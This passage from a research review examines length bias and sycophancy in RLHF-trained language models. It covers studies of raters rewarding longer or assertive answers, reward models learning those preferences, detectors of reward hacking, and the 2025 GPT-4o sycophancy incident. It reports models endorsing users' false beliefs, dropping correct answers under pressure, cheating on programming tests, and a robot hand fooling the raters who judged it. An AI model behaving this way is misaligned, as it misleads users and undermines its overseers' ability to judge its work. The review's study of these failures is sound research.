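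A policy trained against the adaptive reward model produced answers averaging 228 tokens, compared with 261 for a policy trained against the ordinary one. GPT-4o preferred the shorter answers in 37% of comparisons and the longer ones in 28%, and declared the rest ties. Some of the length that the ordinary reward model encouraged was apparently unnecessary, even if people do want longer answers to some questions.

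### Answers that copied ChatGPT's style

Other researchers looked for cases in which raters approved of worse answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied the popular practice of building a cheap chatbot by training an open model on ChatGPT's answers. Many people believed that these imitations had nearly caught up with ChatGPT.

About 70 crowdworkers compared ChatGPT's answers to 255 prompts with those of a model trained to imitate it, without knowing which model had written which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, imitation training lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

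The imitation model had become very good at copying ChatGPT's writing style. To show how close it came, the researchers also compared ChatGPT's answers with a second set of answers from ChatGPT.

| Similarity to ChatGPT's answers | Before imitation training | After | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
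| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

One question asked how one type of reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitation model both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was completely wrong.

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers without expertise or much time can miss factual errors. This is probably true, but they tested it only indirectly. The crowdworkers judged answers to different questions from those in the factual test, and the researchers don't report how many of the answers that crowdworkers approved were wrong. On many of the 255 prompts, the imitation may have been about as good as the model it imitated. The crowdworkers also gave higher ratings to imitations built on larger models, which were more accurate, so they weren't responding to style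 alone.

It is even harder to attribute the ratings to length in particular, since the models copied length, lists and tone together. There is a small hint that length and formatting were not the cause. As the researchers increased the training data from 20 million to 150 million tokens, the share of matching lists rose from 50% to 81% and the correlation in length from 0.51 to 0.62, but the ratings barely improved. The authoritative tone was already there at 20 million tokens.

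### Factual errors compared with brevity

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) separated length from accuracy by deliberately including errors in some answers. They took 40 questions that anyone could understand and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of each answer. Some were correct, and others contained factual errors or imperfect English. Each type came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. Wu and Aji edited the answers where GPT-4 had not followed instructions.

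The major errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga.

The researchers paired every version with every other version, in both orders, for 5,280 comparisons. Crowdworkers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 judged all of them. Twenty "expert" raters, who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning.

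| Answer | Crowdworkers | Expert raters | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

Crowdworkers rated a correct answer 121 points lower when it was half as long, but only 66 points lower when it had several major errors. If ties count as half a win, their ratings imply that a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one about 58% of the time. Experts took off 133 points for brevity and 270 for major errors, so their ratings imply that the same long answer would win only about 31% of the time.

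Crowdworkers' ratings were all fairly close to the starting value of 1,000, which suggests that many of their choices were careless. Careless choices should shrink the penalties for both brevity and major errors, but the crowdworkers' penalty for brevity was nearly the same as the expert raters', and their penalty for major errors was only a quarter as large. They seem to have noticed how long an answer was without reading closely enough to take in what it said.

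Preferring the longer of two correct answers is easier to defend, since it may contain twice as much good advice, but Wu and Aji's second experiment weakens this defence. They asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. Neither the long nor the short correct answers contained factual errors, yet on accuracy alone the crowdworkers rated the long ones at 1056 and the short ones at 963. The expert raters gave them 1180 and 1040, although figures from so few comparisons are rough. Length had apparently affected both groups' judgment of accuracy, where it should have mattered little. GPT-4 seemed less affected, with ratings of 1200 and 1158.

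In the main experiment, however, GPT-4 ranked long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones. Its prompt told it to consider the level of detail, so part of this preference came from following instructions. It sometimes preferred even a long answer with major errors, although its written explanation mentioned them. In those cases GPT-4 gave the errors too little weight, whereas the crowdworkers may have missed them.

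Of the three 2023 studies, this one provides the best evidence that length itself misled raters. The evidence applies mainly to crowdworkers, who supplied many of the preference labels at the time, and is limited to 40 easy questions with artificial errors.

### Errors hidden by a confident tone

Real answers usually contain errors that are harder to spot. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to look for errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by several language models. Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors had much less effect.

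The researchers then varied the tone by giving the models a hidden instruction to answer either assertively, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if they did not. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, marked the errors they found. The researchers also checked a sample of about 60 answers of each kind themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Tone | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by researchers |
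|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, but Hosking and colleagues found the most errors in them. Crowdworkers reported errors at about a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive answers and more than half of it in cautious ones. The samples were small and, as the researchers acknowledge, their own checks were not strictly unbiased, but a difference this large is hard to explain unless crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

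This is the clearest evidence that raters were mistaken, because someone checked the kind of answers they had judged. It concerns tone rather than length, and the two can move in opposite directions, as when a length penalty made a model's answers sound more confident. Tone and length were still partly linked here, because the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

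Overall quality scores rose as answers got longer, until repetition became a problem. That agrees with the benign reading, since the crowdworkers did not reward length without limit. But they also missed much of the repetition when answers sounded knowledgeable. In assertive answers, the researchers found repetition 10.5% of the time and crowdworkers found it 1.2% of the time. When the models used technical language, the figures were 15.2% and 3.2%.

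The study gives less direct evidence on whether missed errors led to approval. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality (0.68), but Hosking and colleagues note that better answers may sound more assertive.

By 2026 researchers had begun to measure a preference for information separately from a preference for length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined AI judges that compare answers about images. In one benchmark, the more informative answer was the wrong one in 32% of the pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the share of such pairs to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that always picked the more informative answer would have scored 68% and then 50%.

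Preferring the longer answer is therefore a reasonable shortcut if it is usually better. None of the three 2023 studies estimated how often the longer answer was better in the preference data that developers used. RLHF can also make the shortcut less reliable, because a policy rewarded for length will learn to write long answers even when the extra text adds nothing.

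## Whether length bias and sycophancy are the same phenomenon

An evaluator who takes length for thoroughness makes much the same mistake as one who takes agreement for good judgment. Both shortcuts often work, since longer answers tend to contain more and users are often right. If the two biases have the same cause, correcting length bias should also reduce sycophancy, and researchers could learn about sycophancy by measuring length, which is much easier than measuring sycophancy directly.

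### What each bias depends on

Length is a property of the answer alone, and anyone can count the tokens without knowing who asked the question. Sycophancy is a relation between the answer and what the user believes. Suppose a reward model gives credit for both:

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + a × length(y) + b × agreement(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, including any opinions the user has stated, y is the answer, and a and b are the sizes of the two biases. For example, the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" agrees with a user who already thought so and corrects a user who thought it was Sydney. The agreement term differs between these two users, while the length term stays the same.

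A length bias pushes the policy towards longer answers whatever the user thinks, while sycophancy pushes it towards what the user already believes, such as Canberra for one user and Sydney for another when the question is Australia's capital. Shapira and colleagues point out that this makes sycophancy hard to remove by balancing the preference data, because the data can cover both sides of a dispute equally and still teach a reward model to favour agreement.

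The two biases also need different tests, because sycophancy shows only when the user's stated opinion changes. Sharma and colleagues varied that opinion in tests of five assistants and found two results that a general preference for long answers can't explain. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

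Whether the rater is also the user matters for sycophancy too. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might reward agreement with a false belief either because the rater knows it is false but finds the agreeing answer kinder, or because the rater shares the belief and thinks the answer is correct. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since that rater shares all of the user's misconceptions. Length can impress a rater whoever asked the question, so there is no obvious reason to expect the same of length bias.

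### Agreement in the preference labels

Both biases can begin in the labels. To find out what raters had rewarded, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features. These included agreement with the user's beliefs, truthfulness, conciseness, rigour and an authoritative tone. They then fitted a formula to predict the raters' choices:

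P(rater prefers A to B) = logistic( α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃ )

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are about equal. Each α measures how much its feature matters when the others are equal. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

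An effect of this size is close to the one in the WebGPT labels, where raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. The comparison is loose because the WebGPT figure doesn't control for other features. Still, a policy trained on those labels more than doubled the length of its answers, so a slight preference for agreement could matter too.

The same analysis suggests that raters rewarded agreement separately from elaboration. It estimates how agreeing with the user affected raters' choices between answers that GPT-4 considered equally concise and rigorous. It could not have separated these effects if agreeable answers had almost always been the more thorough ones, but the estimates for different features were mostly weakly correlated. The exceptions were agreement with the user's stated beliefs and agreement with the user's implied beliefs, which the researchers combined.

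The estimate for agreement could still include some effect of length, because neither conciseness nor rigour is the same as length. GPT-4's instructions defined a concise answer as one that stays on topic and uses fewer unnecessary words, so a long answer without padding could count as concise.

A larger problem is that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined the labels to account for this. They had a language model rate each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it, and separately judge whether the claim was valid. They studied Anthropic's data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a collection of comparisons by annotators in five countries.

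| | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. This is again similar to length, since the longer answer was preferred between 55.7% and 63.1% of the time in Singhal and colleagues' three datasets.

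Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable. When users made valid factual claims, raters favored agreement by about 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin in favor of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter.

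They also describe a subtler risk. If most claims in a dataset are valid, raters may reward agreement for good reasons, but the reward model may still learn that agreement is good in general. Length poses the same problem, because raters who correctly prefer fuller answers can teach a reward model to prefer longer ones.

The high Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, since Arena voters write their own prompts. But Anthropic's crowdworkers were also supposed to judge as if the requests were their own, and the margin in their data was small. The datasets differ in many other ways, and invalid moral claims are only one of many categories. The margins also don't separate the effect of agreement from that of length, so raters may sometimes have chosen the more agreeable answer because it was longer or shorter.

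### What optimisation does to agreement

When Singhal and colleagues trained policies against their ordinary reward models, answers got longer on all three datasets. Sycophancy was less predictable. Sharma and colleagues tracked three forms of it as they optimised against the reward model used to train Claude 2:

- feedback sycophancy, or giving more favourable comments on an argument when the user likes it
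- answer sycophancy, or changing a factual answer to fit the user's suggestion
- mimicry, or repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem

Answer sycophancy and mimicry fell with best-of-N sampling, for N up to 32, but feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. In an earlier 52-billion-parameter assistant, feedback and answer sycophancy rose and mimicry had no clear trend. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

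Even where best-of-N sampling reduced sycophancy, it could have reduced it further. The researchers made a second version of the reward model by starting each conversation with a request for truthful answers. When they used this version to select from the same samples, the results were consistently less sycophantic. The samples evidently included some answers that were more truthful than those the ordinary reward model selected.

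The theory that Shapira and colleagues developed helps to explain why the results were mixed. For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, such as endorsing a false belief, light optimisation changes its frequency by approximately:

change = p × (1 − p) × gap / β

Here p is the share of the supervised model's answers that endorse the belief, and the gap is the average reward of those answers minus the average reward of answers that correct it. If p is 0.3, the gap is 0.2 and β is 1, the change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.042, so agreement rises from 30% to about 34%. If corrections instead have the higher average reward by 0.2, agreement falls to about 26%.

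This is a special case of their covariance rule, which also applies to length. The rule explains how either bias could grow, but the two grow under different conditions. Longer answers seem to have scored higher on most prompts in 2023, judging by the correlations Singhal and colleagues found. Depending on the prompt, however, an answer that agrees with the user can score higher or lower than one that doesn't.

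The effect also depends on the factor p × (1 − p). If the supervised model has learned the correct answer and agrees with the false belief only 1% of the time, the same gap of 0.2 raises that rate by just 0.2 percentage points. Length nearly always varies between answers, but training can increase agreement with a false belief only on prompts where the model sometimes agrees.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct facts, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

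When the researchers then applied best-of-N sampling, sycophancy increased with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. The overall effect of optimisation would therefore depend on the mix of prompts, which may be why Sharma and colleagues found increases in some tests and decreases in others. Answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them may also differ in length, so some of the gaps in score could come from length bias.

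It is hard to predict from how often raters choose agreeing answers whether training on their choices will push a policy toward agreement or away from it. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where that answer endorses something dangerous. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall. However, a Bradley–Terry reward model fits the logarithm of the odds, which is 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth. The average is about −0.09, so the reward model would score agreeing answers lower on average. The margins that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report therefore don't show which way training on those labels would push a policy.

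### When sycophantic answers beat corrections

Length and detail may explain much of the main result of an experiment that is often read as a measure of how much evaluators like agreement. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that brown sugar is healthier than white sugar. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers compared a sycophantic answer, which argued convincingly that the user was right, with two kinds of correction. A bare correction said only that the user was wrong, while an explained correction also said why.

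Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

Because both kinds of correction disagree with the user, a reward model that scored answers only for agreement would have preferred the sycophantic answer to each of them equally often. But adding an explanation made a large difference, so much of the 95% probably reflects a preference for fuller answers over very brief ones. Some of that preference is reasonable, since an explanation helps a person with a misconception more than a flat denial does, and some may be length bias.

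The experiment can't show how much of the 95% is due to elaboration, because the answers differed in other ways. People wrote the bare corrections, and a language model wrote the other two kinds. To imitate a highly capable model that was also sycophantic, the researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic answers to each prompt and kept the one that an earlier reward model scored highest. If the scores followed a bell curve, that answer would be about 3.6 standard deviations above the average. The sycophantic answers were therefore selected for whatever reward models score highly, possibly including length.

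The 45% figure is better evidence of a problem because the sycophantic answer was compared with a correction that gave reasons. But the "hardest" misconceptions were the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, such as the claim that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. The reward model may have scored the wrong answer higher because it failed to identify the claim as false. In that case, the user's belief need not have affected the score. Scoring the same answers after a neutral question about the sun would help distinguish ignorance from sycophancy.

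Crowdworkers without internet access also compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the answers could not flatter them. The comparison instead tested whether a well-written falsehood could persuade someone who couldn't check it.

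Sycophancy and length bias look most alike when evaluators have to rely on how good an answer looks. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study had to do this, and they missed most of the errors in answers with an assertive tone. But evaluators can make such mistakes even when the user has no opinion for the answer to agree with.

Selecting answers with Claude 2's reward model still reduced sycophancy in this experiment. When the researchers used it to choose among 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic, about 75% of the chosen answers to the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic. A reward model that always preferred truthful answers would have reduced this to about 25%. So for many of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available, but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

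### Detectors that work on both biases

By 2026 researchers could test the relationship more directly by training against one bias and measuring the other. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, length bias and cheating on programming tests. They trained a "Hacker" model to find answers that a reward model scored too highly, and a small "Auditor" network to recognise those answers from the reward model's internal activations.

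They then trained a new policy, multiplying the ordinary reward by a power of the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer was genuine. For sycophancy and length they squared the estimate, so an answer with an estimate of 90% kept 81% of its reward, and one with an estimate of 20% kept 4%.

Auditors trained on either sycophancy or length could recognise the other fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen genuine answer above a randomly chosen exploit, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Auditors tested on the same bias they were trained on scored only slightly higher, at 0.82 and 0.79. Between programming and either of the other two, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62.

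The Auditors also worked on more than one bias during policy training. The sycophancy rate in this table comes from a test of whether a model sticks to a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PPO) | 72.4% | 347 |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 |
| Programming | 54.8% | 246 |

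The Auditor trained on length reduced sycophancy 89% as much as the sycophancy Auditor did, and the sycophancy Auditor achieved 91% of the possible reduction in length. These are the strongest results in favour of a common cause.

The last row makes the results less conclusive. The programming Auditor was not much better than chance at recognising sycophancy or excessive length, yet it achieved more than half of the reduction in both, so some of the benefit must come from something more general than recognising the exploit. Multiplying rewards by a number below one weakens them relative to the KL penalty, so the policy stays closer to the supervised model. In the same project's tests on Llama-2-7B, a KL penalty alone lowered the sycophancy rate from 71.8% to 57.6% and average length from 346 to 271 tokens.

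Beigi and colleagues also tried ODIN, which Chen and colleagues had designed to separate length from quality. ODIN reduced sycophancy on Llama-2-7B from 71.8% to 52.3%. An ensemble of reward models, which has no special connection with length, reduced it to 51.9%, so ODIN's result is not good evidence that length bias and sycophancy have a common cause. Both methods also lowered the model's helpfulness score by more than 12 points. They may have reduced sycophancy mainly by limiting how far the policy moved from the supervised model.

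The Auditors may also perform similarly on sycophancy and length simply because both tasks involve ordinary prose, while the programming task involves code. A detector trained on one kind of prose might transfer better to the other than to code.

The Hackers provide a more direct test. If the two biases were the same, a model that learned to exploit a preference for length should also become more sycophantic. Training a Hacker on length raised its sycophancy rate only from 36.2% to 41.8%, while training one on programming raised it to 58.7%. The length Hacker also cheated on programming tests in 22.6% of cases, up from 4.2%. Learning one exploit does seem to encourage others, but these results don't show an especially close link between length and sycophancy.

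### Shorter answers that agreed more

In some settings the two biases should work against each other. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged the writer of each post to be at fault, so an answer that took the writer's side was probably sycophantic.

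Answers that endorsed the writer were 124.5 characters (about 20 words) shorter after the researchers controlled for the model and the prompt, with a 95% confidence interval of 109 to 140. When they asked the models separately for a yes-or-no verdict, they found no reliable association between the verdict and length.

The direction makes sense, because telling people they were wrong usually requires an explanation, while agreeing with them doesn't. It also fits the experiment on misconceptions, in which corrections needed an explanation to compete with sycophantic answers. On prompts like these, a reward model that favours length would tend to favour criticism, which would make the policy less sycophantic.

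Removing a length bias could make sycophancy worse if agreeing answers are shorter. By the same formula that predicts how far each feature shifts in training, removing a reward for length increases features that are negatively correlated with length, as agreement would be here, and decreases those that are positively correlated with it.

Lamparth and colleagues looked for such side effects when they trained a small Llama model with a length penalty. To measure sycophancy, they told the model it was wrong and counted how often it abandoned a correct answer.

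| | Before training | No penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |

The penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy, even at the setting that made the model more confident and less accurate. Confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. The researchers call this "reward bias substitution", meaning that a fix for one bias redirects training towards another.

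This is weak evidence that length and sycophancy can vary independently. The researchers note that the model gave way so often before training that there was little room for an increase. They also tested whether the model would abandon a fact under pressure, while the sycophancy in the Reddit data was taking someone's side in a personal conflict. These may have little to do with each other, and only the second had shown a connection with length.

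The usual tests of a reward model would not detect this kind of substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed collection of answers can distinguish a repair that removed a bias from one that moved it elsewhere. Their proof uses one repaired reward model to train four different starting models. The reward model gets the same test results each time, since neither it nor the test answers have changed. But length correlates with different features in each starting model's answers, so the repair improves some of the resulting policies and harms others.

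They recommend training a policy with the repaired reward model and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together. They found that none of 30 published projects on reducing such biases reported enough to rule out substitution.

### One phenomenon, two, or a shared mechanism

Part of the disagreement is about how to define sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues' broad definition covers any unwanted approval-seeking, including padding an answer because raters like long answers. Under that definition, length bias is a less personal kind of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues and Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy more narrowly, as unwarranted agreement with the user, which excludes padding.

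The better argument that length bias and sycophancy are the same phenomenon is that they have the same cause. An evaluator with limited time or knowledge rewards a trait that usually goes with quality, the reward model learns it as a general rule, and training then produces more of it. The labels also favor length and agreement by similar amounts. If the fault is that evaluators can't check answers properly, better checking should reduce both biases.

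But sycophancy can change even when the evaluator stays the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 finished models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, the same questions with and without a paragraph describing the user. When the description matched the person asking, unwarranted agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else had little effect, and 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation about mathematics, science and programming slightly reduced agreement. The models were responding to who the user was, which a preference for longer answers can't explain.

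The biases also need different remedies. A developer can penalise length by counting tokens. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar penalty for agreement, which subtracts just enough reward to stop training from making a model more sycophantic. It applies only when the user holds a false belief, so the developer needs a way to detect both the false belief and the model's agreement with it. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

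Length bias and sycophancy most plausibly grow through the same mechanism but have different triggers. The covariance rule applies to any behaviour that evaluators reward, and what they reward depends partly on their instructions. WebGPT's raters were told to credit additional information, and its answers got longer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found something similar for agreement when they trained a small Llama model with an AI judge.

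They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because judges who applied them were likely to favour sycophancy, and had a language model write grading instructions for them. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. After 1,000 training steps, unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions emphasised these values and 36.9% when they emphasised the opposite. The gap had been 0.3 points after 10 steps. With 20 values chosen at random, the gap went in either direction.

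On this account, reducing one bias will not necessarily reduce the other, and the relationship between them should vary with the task. A reward for length should discourage sycophancy when agreeing takes fewer words than correcting the user, and encourage it when a sycophantic answer has to argue at length for a false claim. Researchers could test this by scoring short and long versions of both agreeing and correcting answers, then rescoring them after changing only what the user claims to believe.

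## What length bias added to the argument about pleasing evaluators

Cotra's argument concerned powerful future models, while most of the evidence about length comes from small chatbots. The evidence bears on some parts of the argument much more than others, so it helps to divide the argument into four steps:

1. Evaluators make systematic mistakes about which answers are good.
2. Reward models learn these mistakes.
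3. Optimisation makes a policy exploit them more and more.
4. More capable models will find mistakes that evaluators can't see and therefore can't correct.

The first step of the argument depends on raters' errors being systematic. If raters err independently, collecting more labels averages out their mistakes. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* explains, this doesn't work when many raters lean the same way. More labels then only give a more precise estimate of their shared bias.

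All four steps appear in a survey from July 2023, three months before the main length study. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts the known problems into tractable ones and fundamental ones, which developers could overcome only with a method that is no longer RLHF. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. They add that a reward model learns what people approve of instead of what benefits them, and that it can pick up accidental features even when every label is correct. For the fourth step, they cite tests in a range of environments where reward hacking became more likely as the trained systems became more capable.

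In one example, raters watched flat images of a robotic hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, and the raters couldn't tell the difference. The system was not very capable, but the raters had no view from the side. Whether mistakes stay hidden therefore depends on what evaluators can observe as well as on how capable the model is.

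### What the length studies added

The length results support the second and third steps well. On WebGPT, a slight preference for longer answers in the labels became a strong correlation between length and reward, and the policy's answers more than doubled in length. The results support the first step less well, because a rater who prefers a longer answer may be right. The best evidence that raters make mistakes is that Wu and Aji's crowdworkers rated long correct answers as more accurate than short correct ones. The length results provide no direct evidence for the fourth step, since anyone can see that an answer is long.

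Researchers could also measure length on any prompt, at any point in training, without an answer key. By tracking token counts, they could see that training was making responses longer and investigate the change, though the counts alone didn't show whether the extra text was useful.

Singhal and colleagues used public data, so they could trace the preference for longer answers from the labels through the reward model to the trained policy. They released their code and models, and the experiments took little enough compute for others to repeat. Fitting the WebGPT reward model took about an hour on two GPUs, and training a policy took about 16 hours.

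The source of sycophancy has been harder to trace. Anthropic trained Claude 2's reward model on a mixture of human and AI judgments, and Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy even before reinforcement learning began. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of models from five open families, starting with the base models. Base models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did so to some extent. Some of those versions appear to have been trained only to imitate example answers, so preference training may not be the whole cause.

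The length results also showed the usual way of checking progress counting a fault as an improvement. Casper and colleagues had warned that developers often judge a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people whether they like the results, so the same mistakes can affect both training and evaluation. Singhal and colleagues used AI judges instead of people, and the judges rated a policy trained on length alone about as highly as one trained on a learned reward. Some of the length-trained policy's improvement may have been real, but the win rates could not show how much. The same thing happened on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, where *ODIN* reports that open models climbed by exploiting GPT-4's preference for length.

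OpenAI had a more extreme case, involving sycophancy, in April 2025. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse almost anything a user said. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it replied that this was "incredibly powerful". OpenAI released the update on 25 April and withdrew it three days later. This case also belongs with the first three steps, because the training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics even though the fault was obvious in use.

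### Who connected length bias with sycophancy

Singhal and colleagues released their paper on 5 October 2023, and Sharma and colleagues released theirs on 23 October. Both papers describe flawed preferences that reward models learn and training can reinforce, yet neither group seems to have drawn on work about the other's subject. Even in their July 2024 revision, Singhal and colleagues cite no work on sycophancy, nor do they cite Cotra's essay or the survey by Casper and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues cite both the essay and the survey, but their main text cites no study of length bias.

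The two groups studied the problem for different reasons. Tomasz Korbak co-wrote both the survey and the sycophancy paper, which was meant to test a hypothesis of Cotra's. Singhal and colleagues wanted to know whether length was a meaningful feature of good answers or a spurious correlation, and concluded that the field needed better preference data and better evaluation.

Other researchers who worked on length at the time also treated it mainly as an engineering fault. Shen and colleagues described a reward model that takes shortcuts, "misleadingly assuming that humans prefer longer responses". In *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), Lambert and Calandra used the term "objective mismatch" to mean that reward models, policy training and evaluation have different objectives, and that developers wrongly assume progress on one brings progress on the others. Their examples of the resulting faults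 in ChatGPT include verbosity, hedging, self-doubt and refusals, but not sycophancy.

The survey by Casper and colleagues appeared too early to cite the main length study, but its discussion of RLHF's faults also omits the earlier measurements of length. The discussion covers sycophancy, overconfidence and evasive answers. Casper and colleagues were cautious about blaming RLHF for sycophancy, noting that it also occurs in models without RLHF and that it was unclear how much RLHF contributed.

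Sharma and colleagues related their findings to Cotra's "Sycophants" in a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. The post doesn't mention length. It suggested that a model trained on human feedback to write reliable code might instead learn to write bugs that people can't detect, but acknowledged that reality didn't match the theory neatly.

Most people who drew the parallel seem to have done so later. In March 2024, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* presented verbosity as a case of the reward exploitation that Casper and colleagues, among others, had discussed. That September, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues listed verbose, assertive and sycophantic answers as flawed answers that people tend to approve. In his course slides, Lambert groups sycophancy, verbosity and formatting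 as biases in preference data that training amplifies. His textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes over-optimisation as a route to misalignment, with sycophancy as the prominent example.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, draw the closest connection between verbosity and sycophancy. They argue that a reward model compresses many qualities into one number, so very different answers can get the same score, and the policy moves towards whichever are easiest to produce. They place both on the lowest of four levels of reward hacking, where a policy exaggerates surface features that correlate with high scores. The higher levels are, in order, fabricating reasoning, manipulating the evaluator, and tampering with the tests or tools.

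Wang and colleagues think models can progress from the lower levels of the classification to the higher ones. The classification is sensible, but putting length bias on the bottom level isn't evidence that a model that pads its answers will go on to manipulate its evaluators.

### Pleasing the raters or pleasing the reward model

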